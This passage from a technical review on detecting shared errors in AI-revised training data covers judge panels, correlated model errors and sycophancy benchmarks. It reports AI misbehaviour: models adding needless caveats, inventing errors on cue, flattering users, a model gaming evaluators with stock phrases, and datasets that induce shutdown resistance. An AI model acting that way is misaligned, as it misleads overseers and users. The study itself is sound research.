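To apply the floor to revisions, a developer could take factual claims from them, such as "Mars has three moons", and add "not" to form the opposites. The same method could work for hedging, with statements such as "This answer needs another caveat" and "This answer needs no further caveats". The statements in each pair must contradict each other. "This drug can cause drowsiness" and "This drug can cause insomnia" may both be true, so models that rightly accepted both would seem to share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges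 text that another wrote.

A model's uncertainty can help reviewers decide where to look for the hidden errors, which the floor does not identify. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. Among the most doubtful tenth, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all accepted claims. Classifiers trained to recognise shared errors worked well on the dataset they were trained on but much less well on new ones.

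### What judges' scores cannot reveal

Some pipelines have several models score each revision. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share, however many models there are.

Suppose three judges all score a plain answer at 6 and a hedged revision at 8. The scores would be the same whether the revision is two points better or the two are equally good and all three judges overrate hedging by two points.

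The proof generalises this example. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's usual leniency on that prompt, and an error. Suppose each response's true quality increases by some amount and every judge's error on that response decreases by the same amount. These amounts can be any numbers, positive or negative, that average zero over the responses. Every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores, including averages, correlations and disagreements. But the shared error has changed, so it cannot be calculated from the scores.

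Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part plus an independent part of its own. With J judges, the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean score, is (J − 1)/J times the variance of the independent part. The error variance of the mean score is the shared variance plus 1/J of the independent variance. For two panels of four judges with the same usual leniency, this could give:

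| | Shared error variance | Each judge's independent variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Panel B | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Panel A's judges disagree a tenth as much as panel B's, but panel A's mean score has twice the error variance of panel B's. A developer who keeps only the revisions that judges agree on could therefore keep the most biased ones.

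The consistency floor does not contradict this proof, because it relies on knowing that exactly one statement in each pair is true, which the scores do not show. Afrin and Shihab show that detecting a shared error always requires an additional assumption like this or an outside reference, such as human ratings.

If the developer measures every judge's error by subtracting the same reference score, any mistake in the reference appears in all the measured errors and looks like a bias the judges share. For example, if the reference's noise has a variance of 0.5, panel B would seem to have a shared error variance of 0.5 even though it has none.

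A second reference can remove this effect. The developer measures the judges' errors once against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets. The references' noise drops out if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. References that meet this condition are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

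### Estimating shared error from imperfect references

People who write reference answers may have the same biases as the judges, for example if both prefer longer text. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a method that accounts for such shared biases. It needs at least two judges and two references, and it assumes that a single common factor causes all the error they share. A judge's score is then the true quality plus the common error plus independent noise. A reference's score has the same parts but may contain more or less of the common error, or none.

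Let K be the covariance between two judges' scores, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each reference, and P the covariance between the two references. The variance of true quality is

(KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Suppose K is 6, M₁ and M₂ are both 5, and P is 4.5. The formula gives a variance for true quality of (27 − 25)/(10.5 − 10), or 4. K, the covariance between two judges' scores, is the sum of the variances of true quality and the common error, so the common error has a variance of 6 − 4, or 2.

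A developer who assumed that the first reference was free of the common error would attribute all of that reference's covariance of 5 with the judges to true quality. This would leave only 1 for the common error, half the correct value. The second reference would also appear unbiased, although both references contain some of the error.

The estimator fails if the judges share some other error that the references do not. Judges from the same model family might share such an error, so Sunkavalli recommends calculating K only from pairs of judges in different families. No similar remedy exists when all the judges use the same prompt template, and Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator in that case. This advice would exclude many ordinary panels, in which every judge receives the same instructions.

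The formula also misses any bias that affects judges and references equally, because it counts that bias as quality. If a reference contains nearly as much of the common error as the judges do, the denominator approaches zero and the estimates become unstable. When judges and references all use a scale with only a few steps, such as 1 to 5, the same data can fit a correlation of either 0.30 or 0.80 between a reference's errors and the common error.

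Sunkavalli's method works in simulations, but neither of the two real panels examined passed its preliminary test of whether a panel fits the model. One panel consisted of three people who rated 431 stories, the other of six language models from different providers that scored 499 items. For the language models, Sunkavalli built artificial references with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Using the estimator despite the failed test gave 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

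### Changing what should not matter

A developer can also look for systematic errors without trusted answers by changing a part of the prompt that shouldn't affect the correct revision. If the revisions then shift in a consistent direction, at least some of them are wrong.

Suppose a reviser rewrites 400 answers twice, once with the usual instruction to find faults and once with a neutral instruction that allows it to find none. It adds a warning under both instructions in 10 cases, only under the usual one in 50, and only under the neutral one in 6. Whether an answer needs a warning does not depend on how the developer words the instruction. Random variation between draws could explain some of the 56 differences, but it should produce about as many in each direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

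Reviewers could then read only those 56 pairs to find out which instruction produces better revisions. The 10 warnings that appeared both times may still be errors, since a reviser may add a needless warning however the instruction is worded.

### Reversing the user's opinion

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, apply this idea to sycophancy. They add an opinion to a question, then reverse the opinion and leave everything else the same. With "yes" as the reference answer, their score is

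S = log₁₀[(P(yes | nudged towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged away from yes) + τ)]

P is the share of questions that the model answers with "yes", and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 60 per cent of questions when the user leans towards "yes" and 30 per cent when the user leans away from it, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores zero.

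The researchers tested six models on questions with no agreed right answer. When the models judged whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a ratio of about 1.3) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (a ratio of about 3.3). The models generally moved further when the user sounded more certain, especially if the user phrased the opinion as a command.

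Extreme scores need caution because a single answer can change them a lot. One kind of wording gave Mistral a score of 5.97 when the task was to choose the better of two answers. With 500 questions, the formula gives a score that high only if the model never picks the reference answer when nudged away from it. Picking it once would lower the score to about 2.7, so a developer should also report the plain difference between the two percentages.

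Claude Haiku 4.5's average score on debate questions was slightly negative because it tended to move away from the user's opinion. That is also a systematic error, and a test that counted only agreement would not detect it. Telling models not to be sycophantic lowered some models' scores and raised others. Worked examples in which a model considered the opposite opinion before answering were more effective, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. But these examples moved Haiku further from the user's view.

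For personal advice, a developer can give the model the same conflict told from each side. The ELEPHANT benchmark that Yang and colleagues used includes such pairs. A model that tells both narrators they were not at fault is siding with the user, at least if somebody was at fault. As with the consistency floor, the evidence is a contradiction between two answers.

### Rewording the critique request

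Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how the wording of a request affects the number of faults a model reports. Six models looked for errors in 123 essay passages, each with three to seven marked errors. They received either a neutral question ("Does this text have errors?"), a statement that errors existed, or a false statement of how many there were. The table shows how many more errors the models reported than the annotator had marked, on average:

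| Model | Neutral question | Told that errors exist | Told two too many | Told two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The last two columns cover the same passages, but the error counts stated in the prompts differ by four. Between the two, the number of errors reported by the GPT and Claude models changed by 3.3 to 3.7, while the number reported by the Gemini models hardly changed. In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found one when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it added five unsupported ones, including spaces that did not exist. A critique instruction that asks for three improvements could similarly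 lead a model to invent flaws in a good answer.

Stating only that errors existed changed little. But every passage did contain errors, so the result does not show what a model would do with a faultless answer.

Asking a model to look for one kind of fault can also make it report that fault too often. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that a prompt aimed at missing steps found 11 percentage points more of them than a prompt listing several error types. But the narrower prompt also raised the rate of false alarms on sound reasoning from 20 to 50 per cent and made the model worse at finding other errors. Constitutional AI's critique instructions may carry a similar risk, since many of them cover only harm.

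The test shows that a prompt's wording affects the models' verdicts, but it doesn't always show which wording is better. When Jin and Chen asked models to explain their verdicts and propose fixes, the models rejected more programs. Most of the extra rejections were of correct programs, but without labels to show this, the models could have seemed more careful.

It is unclear what a neutral request should contain, so comparing several wordings is safer than treating one as the standard. Stav and colleagues told the critic not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to reply "No errors found" if it was sound. But in the same prompt they described the critic as "strict, skeptical, and meticulous". In Zhang's comparison of five instructions, the neutral one was to keep the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, which favours the first answer.

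### Swapping the order

When a judge chooses between an original answer and its revision, their order should not affect the choice. Suppose the judge prefers the revision 70 per cent of the time when the revision comes second and 40 per cent when it comes first. The 30-point gap is an effect of position, and a pipeline that always put the revision second would select too many revisions.

Swapping the order also helps separate position effects from sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly in both orders, then tested whether a user's wrong opinion changed the answer. Without an answer key, a developer could still set aside the items on which the model's choice changes with the order.

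The size of any measured effect depends on how the test is set up. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks usually fix the number of turns, the wording of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, although these choices can affect the result. It cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. These tests should therefore use the pipeline's own prompts.

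## Testing a revision set by fine-tuning on a sample

The same errors can ruin one student model and leave another unharmed. In Egashira and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, rewarding the word "python" ruined base models but did not harm a model already tuned to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word during training. Inspecting the revisions is therefore not enough to determine what a particular student will learn from them, and the most direct test is to train that student on a sample.

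### Three training sets

The test adapts two earlier designs. Burns and colleagues compared equally inaccurate labels with different kinds of mistake, and Lee and colleagues varied the amount of data. It needs three training sets with the same prompts:

- the revisions as the pipeline produced them
- trusted answers with random errors added, until the error rate matches that of the revisions
- clean trusted answers.

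The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside about 500 prompts with trusted answers for scoring. Keep related prompts on the same side of the split, as Burns and colleagues did with items that shared a question or premise.
2. Run the pipeline on all the prompts, including the held-out ones, and measure the revisions' error rate. The held-out revisions will show whether the student repeats the reviser's mistakes.
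3. Add the random errors. They should take the same form as the reviser's mistakes, such as one plausible year in place of another, because a student can easily learn to ignore obvious nonsense. If the mistakes concern caveats, add some to certain answers and remove some from others.
4. Draw samples of several sizes from each set, such as 250, 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Train a fresh copy of the student on each sample for the same number of steps. Otherwise a larger sample would also mean more training.
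5. Have every trained student, and the untrained one, answer the held-out prompts at temperature 1 and with greedy decoding.

The developer should repeat each run with several random seeds. In Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiments, models trained on identical data with different seeds varied widely in accuracy on harder problems.

Three sets, three sizes and three seeds make 27 runs. LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole network, reduces the computing resources they need. It seems to be a fair substitute for full fine-tuning, at least for measuring how a habit spreads. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model to give unsafe advice, the slopes relating its rates of unsafe advice on trained and untrained topics differed by at most 0.13 between the two methods.

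Trusted answers may cost more than computing time. A developer with only a few hundred trusted answers can keep them all for scoring and train the student on the revisions alone. This still shows whether the student makes fewer errors than its training data contains and whether more data helps, but it doesn't show how much harm random errors would have done at the same error rate.

### Reading the results

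The numbers in the next two tables are invented. In both cases, 20 per cent of the revisions are wrong. All columns except the last give error rates on all held-out prompts. The last column gives the share of held-out prompts with wrong revisions for which the student trained on revisions makes the same mistake under greedy decoding.

In the first case, the mistakes are unrelated and spread over many wrong answers.

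**Invented results for random errors**

| Training examples | Revisions, temperature 1 | Revisions, greedy | Random errors, greedy | Clean answers, greedy | Same mistake as the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | 13% | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 23% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Under greedy decoding, the student makes far fewer errors than its training data contains, improves with more data, and does about as well as the student trained on random errors. At temperature 1, it makes slightly more errors than the revisions contain, because it reproduces their error rate and adds a few mistakes of its own.

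In the second case, a quarter of the prompts are of one recognisable kind, and 80 per cent of the revisions for those prompts contain the same mistake. All the other revisions are right.

**Invented results for systematic errors**

| Training examples | Revisions, temperature 1 | Revisions, greedy | Random errors, greedy | Clean answers, greedy | Same mistake as the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
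| 250 | 21% | 20% | 12% | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 26% | 7% | 5% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 23% | 27% | 4% | 3% | 98% |

When the reviser's errors are systematic, more data makes the student worse under greedy decoding, because it learns to make the mistake on nearly every prompt of the kind the reviser gets wrong. With 4,000 examples, random errors lower the student's accuracy by 1 percentage point compared with clean answers, while the reviser's errors lower it by 24. At temperature 1, the error rate is 23 per cent in both cases, so a developer who tested only at that temperature could not tell them apart by error rate.

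Small differences between these figures could easily be due to chance. With 500 held-out prompts, an error rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Only about 100 of those prompts would have a wrong revision, so the figures in the last column could be off by as much as 10 points.

The student may also share the reviser's mistakes before any training, especially if it is the reviser or an earlier copy of it. The developer should therefore compare the last column with the same figure for the untrained student and a student trained on clean answers. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule, counting a fault as learned only if it became significantly more common than in the untrained model, and by more than fine-tuning on harmless data usually changed it. Significance alone was too sensitive, since a shift of half a percentage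 point could pass with 200 questions.

### Mixed errors and minority errors

Suppose instead that half of the wrong revisions share one mistake, which appears in 80 per cent of the revisions for an eighth of the prompts, and the other half are unrelated. With enough data, the greedy student would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the student trained on random errors. It would repeat about half of the reviser's mistakes. A developer who compared the 15 per cent only with the revisions' 20 per cent might wrongly conclude that the errors were random. Measuring the error rate for each kind of prompt would show where the shared mistake was.

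A systematic error can also produce results like those in the first table if it appears in only a minority of revisions for every kind of prompt, as the needless apology does. The developer should count such errors separately and give most weight to results at the temperature at which people will use the student.

### What can mislead

A short run can make systematic errors look harmless, because a student model may improve before it starts to copy them, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments often did. Saving copies of the student during training and scoring each one would show whether the errors were still increasing at the end. The test should also make at least as many passes through its data as the planned full run.

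Training for many passes can also cause memorisation. If every run has the same number of steps, the student sees each example in a set of 250 16 times as often as each example in a set of 4,000, so some of the apparent benefit of more data may come from less memorisation. Comparing the three training sets at the same size avoids this. If a held-out prompt paraphrases a training prompt, the student may also repeat a wrong answer it memorised, which makes a random error look like a learned pattern.

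The score has to measure the bias in question. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format. A test of the same facts in another format could miss this. Chen and colleagues found that removing suspect training examples often reduced misconduct on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. A developer worried about hedging should therefore count hedges in full answers.

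An overall error rate can also obscure a habit that appears in only a few revisions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered 5 per cent of the supervised examples and 5 per cent of the preference pairs used to train a model, which was enough to teach it traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality.

To save money, a developer might test a smaller student than the one intended for use, but the smaller model may be unable to recognise the pattern. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how well results from one model carry over to others. The researchers searched for ordinary-looking datasets that taught a model with 1.7 billion parameters some unrelated behaviour, such as acting distressed. They then fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters,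 on each dataset. The behaviour became more common in all five models for 72 per cent of the datasets, and in the largest model for 82 per cent. The share affecting all five was 53 per cent among datasets from which none of three auditing models could identify the behaviour.

These figures measure how often an effect found in a small model also appears in others, but not how often a larger model would have an effect that the small one lacks, because the search kept only datasets that had affected the small model. Some datasets did not produce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. If the budget is limited, testing a small sample on the intended student is probably safer than testing a large sample on a smaller one.

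### Small runs in pretraining

Developers have more experience with small proxy runs in pretraining, where they use them to choose between datasets. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. The losses of models trained with 175 times less compute generally rose and fell with those of the large models, even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. With 370 times less, the match was poor on two of six tests, both question-answering tests. *DataDecide* (2025), a similar study with 25 datasets, found some tasks hard to predict at every size.

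*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. With a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 datasets from small models had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned larger models. Such a low rate may not suit a test for biases, because it keeps the student close to its starting point, and the student may never learn to copy the errors. These studies also compared datasets mainly by loss, which may barely change when a model learns to add a stock warning.

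### Predicting the result from the data

One check that takes little compute is whether the revisions are wrong on the same prompts as the untrained student. *SIMIT* (2026), a method for training models on images and text, measures this because errors concentrated on a model's existing failures reinforce them, while errors unrelated to the input may do little harm. Suppose the student fails on 300 of 1,000 prompts and the revisions are wrong on 200. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 60 of the wrong revisions would fall on prompts the student fails. If 150 do, the revisions are wrong on half of those prompts but on only 7 per cent of the rest. Some overlap is likely even with random errors, though, because hard prompts are hard for both models.

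Another approach is to have people or models read the data and predict its effects. In 63 per cent of trials in Ye and colleagues' study, machine-learning researchers named a behaviour that the dataset would cause, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 86 per cent, but this overstates its skill. It named the intended behaviour in only 57 per cent of trials, and most of its other successes came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

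Chen and colleagues tested their forecasting system on faults such as sycophancy and deception, using models and datasets it had not seen. Frontier models that read examples and gave a probability had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, while their system reached 0.80. In their system, one model inspected the dataset and another rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misconduct. The system then combined these ratings with how common the fault usually was after training and how often the untrained student showed it. On a test set with equal numbers of faults that emerged and faults that did not, it was right 70 per cent of the time. It also did better than frontier models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data.

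### Using a model's internal features

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a dataset's effect by running its examples through the untrained model and averaging the model's internal features. They then added this average to the features while the model answered test questions. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite when the training data had been designed to promote it without seeming to:

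| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close, the third was far too low, and the fourth was in the wrong direction. Ordinary training data lowered the New York figure further, to 0.8 per cent, so the drop was not specific to the biased data. A test without ordinary data for comparison would not have revealed this. The researchers tried several strengths for the added features and reported the best result. They did not test datasets that mixed biased and ordinary examples, as most revision sets would.

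Internal features may be more useful for finding which revisions to remove. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) scored each training example by how strongly it matched a direction in the model's features that represented a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. They checked the scores by removing examples and retraining. The simplest version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard method that estimates each example's effect on the trained parameters. On a set of real conversations, training on the 5 per cent of examples that this version rated safest preserved the model's score for following instructions and reduced its malice score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

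The simple version worked best when the training examples resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all when they were mathematics solutions that contained mistakes. It might therefore find needless warnings in medical revisions but miss false corrections in calculations.

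## Whether varied revisers make errors independent

If one reviser's habits appear throughout a revision set, the developer can vary how it produces the revisions by drawing principles at random, wording the critique request in several ways, or dividing the prompts among several models.

Varying the critique instructions doesn't reduce a bias that they all share. Suppose four instructions lead a reviser to add 3, 2, 2 and 1 needless caveats on average. Drawing one of them at random for each prompt makes the number of caveats less predictable, but the average is still 2. A fifth instruction would lower the average only if it led the reviser to add fewer than 2. Constitutional AI drew from 16 pairs of instructions, none of which penalised excess caution, so the random draw probably did little to prevent needless warnings.

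### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of more than 350 models overlap. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They left out right answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

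| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong options were random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if both models have the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

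The last three rows come from a regression that separates these influences. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer, so two strong models from rival companies may make more similar mistakes than two weak models from one company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

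The agreement rate would be about 60 per cent if three quarters of the wrong answers to each question fell on one option. If only 40 per cent of a set of answers were right, the common wrong option would make up 45 per cent of the set, and a student model using greedy decoding would choose it.

Some of this overlap may have innocent causes. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth and so attract better models. Mislabelled questions would also raise the rate, because accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the answer key marks wrong.

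Newer models still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to fail in different places. "Wrong" here means different from the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions did not state.

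### Nine judges and simulated independent voters

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from May 2026, measured how much this overlap weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The study counted the label chosen most often by 100 people as correct.

The nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. By the effective-number formula, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

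To find out how accurate an independent panel would have been, the study simulated one:

1. It sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, as a measure of difficulty.
2. For each judge and each group, it counted how often the judge gave each label when a given label was right.
3. For each item, it drew a label for every judge from these frequencies, without regard to the other judges' labels, and took the majority.
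4. It repeated the draw 10,000 times per item and averaged the accuracy.

The simulated panel was right about 94 per cent of the time, and the real one was right 72.0 per cent of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent. The simulated judges were individually no more accurate than the real ones, averaging about 68 per cent, but they made mistakes on different items, so the judges who were right could outvote those who were wrong. In the real panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label.

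No real panel could be expected to reach 94 per cent. Three difficulty groups are a crude adjustment, and an item can mislead every model for a reason that human disagreement does not show. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share of the gap explained by difficulty from 6.8 to 13.5 per cent, leaving most of the gap unexplained.

Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. It was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the highest for any pair was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family had an effective number of 1.93 independent judges. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement.

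Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But all nine judges received the same wording in each run, so the study did not test whether giving them different wordings would make their errors more independent.

### Steadier scores with the same bias

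A larger panel can look more trustworthy without being much less biased. The biases of the twelve evaluators in Arbuzov's panel correlate at 0.9, so the panel is equivalent to only 1.1 independent evaluators. It removes most of a single evaluator's noise but keeps about 95 per cent of that evaluator's varying bias. Repeating the panel's judgment would therefore give nearly the same score each time, and a developer could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

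Errors that judges share matter more when a pipeline keeps the highest-scoring item, because selection favours whatever the panel overrates. Arbuzov calculates this effect for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, with judges whose noise is twice as large as their biases. Compared with one judge, ten judges with unrelated biases reduce the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality by 68 per cent. If the biases correlate at 0.9, ten judges reduce it by 49 per cent, and adding more judges could never reduce it by more than 57 per cent. The same calculation would apply to choosing among 20 revisions of one answer.

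Less similar judges can still make the panel worse if they are more biased. The limit depends on the variance of the biases times their correlation, which is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 in Arbuzov's example. Judges with biases twice as large but a correlation of only 0.5 would raise that product to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

How deeply the models differ also matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined reward models to make the reward harder for a language model to exploit. The combinations worked better when the reward models were pretrained with different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. But all the reward models still shared some error patterns, which the language model exploited. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when n unbiased reward models are combined, the gap between the trained model's true reward and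 the best achievable shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, but mistakes the reward models share do not shrink this way.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows that a model can learn to exploit a panel of evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small model on school mathematics and rewarded it when an evaluator model judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Telling the evaluator the true answer on 1 per cent of prompts largely prevented the collapse.

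A student trained on a fixed revision set cannot search for weaknesses like this. The result is more relevant to pipelines that repeatedly generate and select revisions, where a few trusted answers may help more than several extra judges.

### From judgments to revisions

These studies concern verdicts on fixed options. Free text can be wrong in many more ways, so two revisers might make exactly the same false correction less often. But revisers do seem to share biases in style and emphasis. The three commercial models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested moved student essays in much the same direction, and all 39 changes of style that van Nuenen measured went the same way in three models.

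A developer also cannot average revisions as one averages scores, because the student learns how common each kind of text is. Suppose three revisers each rewrite a random third of the answers to medical questions, and a reviser with a certain habit adds a needless warning 75 per cent of the time. For a student that fits the data perfectly and makes a single choice about the warning, the rates are:

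| Revisers with the habit | Revisions with the warning | Student at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Two of three | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| All three | 75% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

With several revisers, one reviser's habit can appear in only a minority of the revisions, and sampling at a low temperature then suppresses it. This is the strongest reason to use several revisers, and the effect is the same as in the voting among simulated experts whose errors were independent by design. Using several revisers does not remove a habit they all share.

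The developer has to assign revisers to prompts at random. If one model rewrites all the medical answers, its habits will still be the most common ones in the medical data, no matter how many models revise the other answers. Even with random assignment, a student that starts an answer in one reviser's style may continue in that style. Under greedy decoding, the student could then start with the most common opening and reproduce the other habits of a reviser that uses it.

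### Students trained on several sources

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, directly compared fine-tuning on one source model with fine-tuning on several. They took about 15,000 questions and trained Llama models on answers written either by a Llama model alone or by four models from different companies. These were ordinary answers, not revisions. The students then compared pairs of news summaries. One score measured how strongly a student favoured Llama's summaries over others, and another how strongly it favoured machine-written summaries over human ones. Zero means no preference:

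| Student | Size of the source models | Favours Llama: one source | Four sources | Favours machine text: one source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Small | 0.193 | 0.159 | 0.368 | 0.309 |
| Llama 70B | Small | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.598 | 0.488 |
| Llama 70B | Medium | 0.179 | 0.126 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Llama 70B | Large | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.613 | 0.613 |

With medium and large sources, the results fit the theory well. Mixing weakened the preference for one family but barely changed the preference for machine text, which the sources presumably shared. But with small sources, mixing weakened both preferences. Schaffelder and Gatt caution that their sources also differed in style and safety training, so they can't attribute the changes to diversity alone. Some of the machine summaries may also have been better, so preferring machine text was not always an error.

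The models' answers in the training data also shared a bias toward length. They averaged about three times the length of the human answers, and even the relatively brief ones from Command R+ were more than twice as long. No mixture of these models' answers could therefore have trained a student model to write at human length.

But when the sources were large models, mixing them also made the 70B student more likely to give harmful, well-written answers to disguised harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that the student may have received conflicting signals because the sources refused in different ways.

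Variety seems most useful when a source knows things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on smaller models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap. On test questions that the supervisor got right but the same student trained on correct labels got wrong, the students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2 per cent right, so they had learned something from the supervisor that correct labels had not taught them. A developer could compare a reviser's mistakes with the student's before choosing it. The choice may become harder, because Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable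 models make more similar mistakes.

Using several models can also slow the decline in performance caused by repeated self-training. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of training data among different numbers of models and ran ten rounds of self-training. Over the long run, performance declined less with more models than with a single dominant one.

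Many studies with several teachers are weaker evidence about independence because their methods also use known correct answers. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, had three models propose each step of a mathematical solution, then kept the steps that made the known answer most probable. This filter can remove an error even if all three teachers share it. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026), in which teachers criticise and refine one another's solutions, reports gains of 3.6 to 23 per cent over other methods with several teachers. That comparison measures how well the method combines teachers, not how much better several teachers are than one. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) cites evidence that combining teachers with mismatched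 styles of reasoning can disrupt what a student learns.

### Offsetting a bias with opposed instructions

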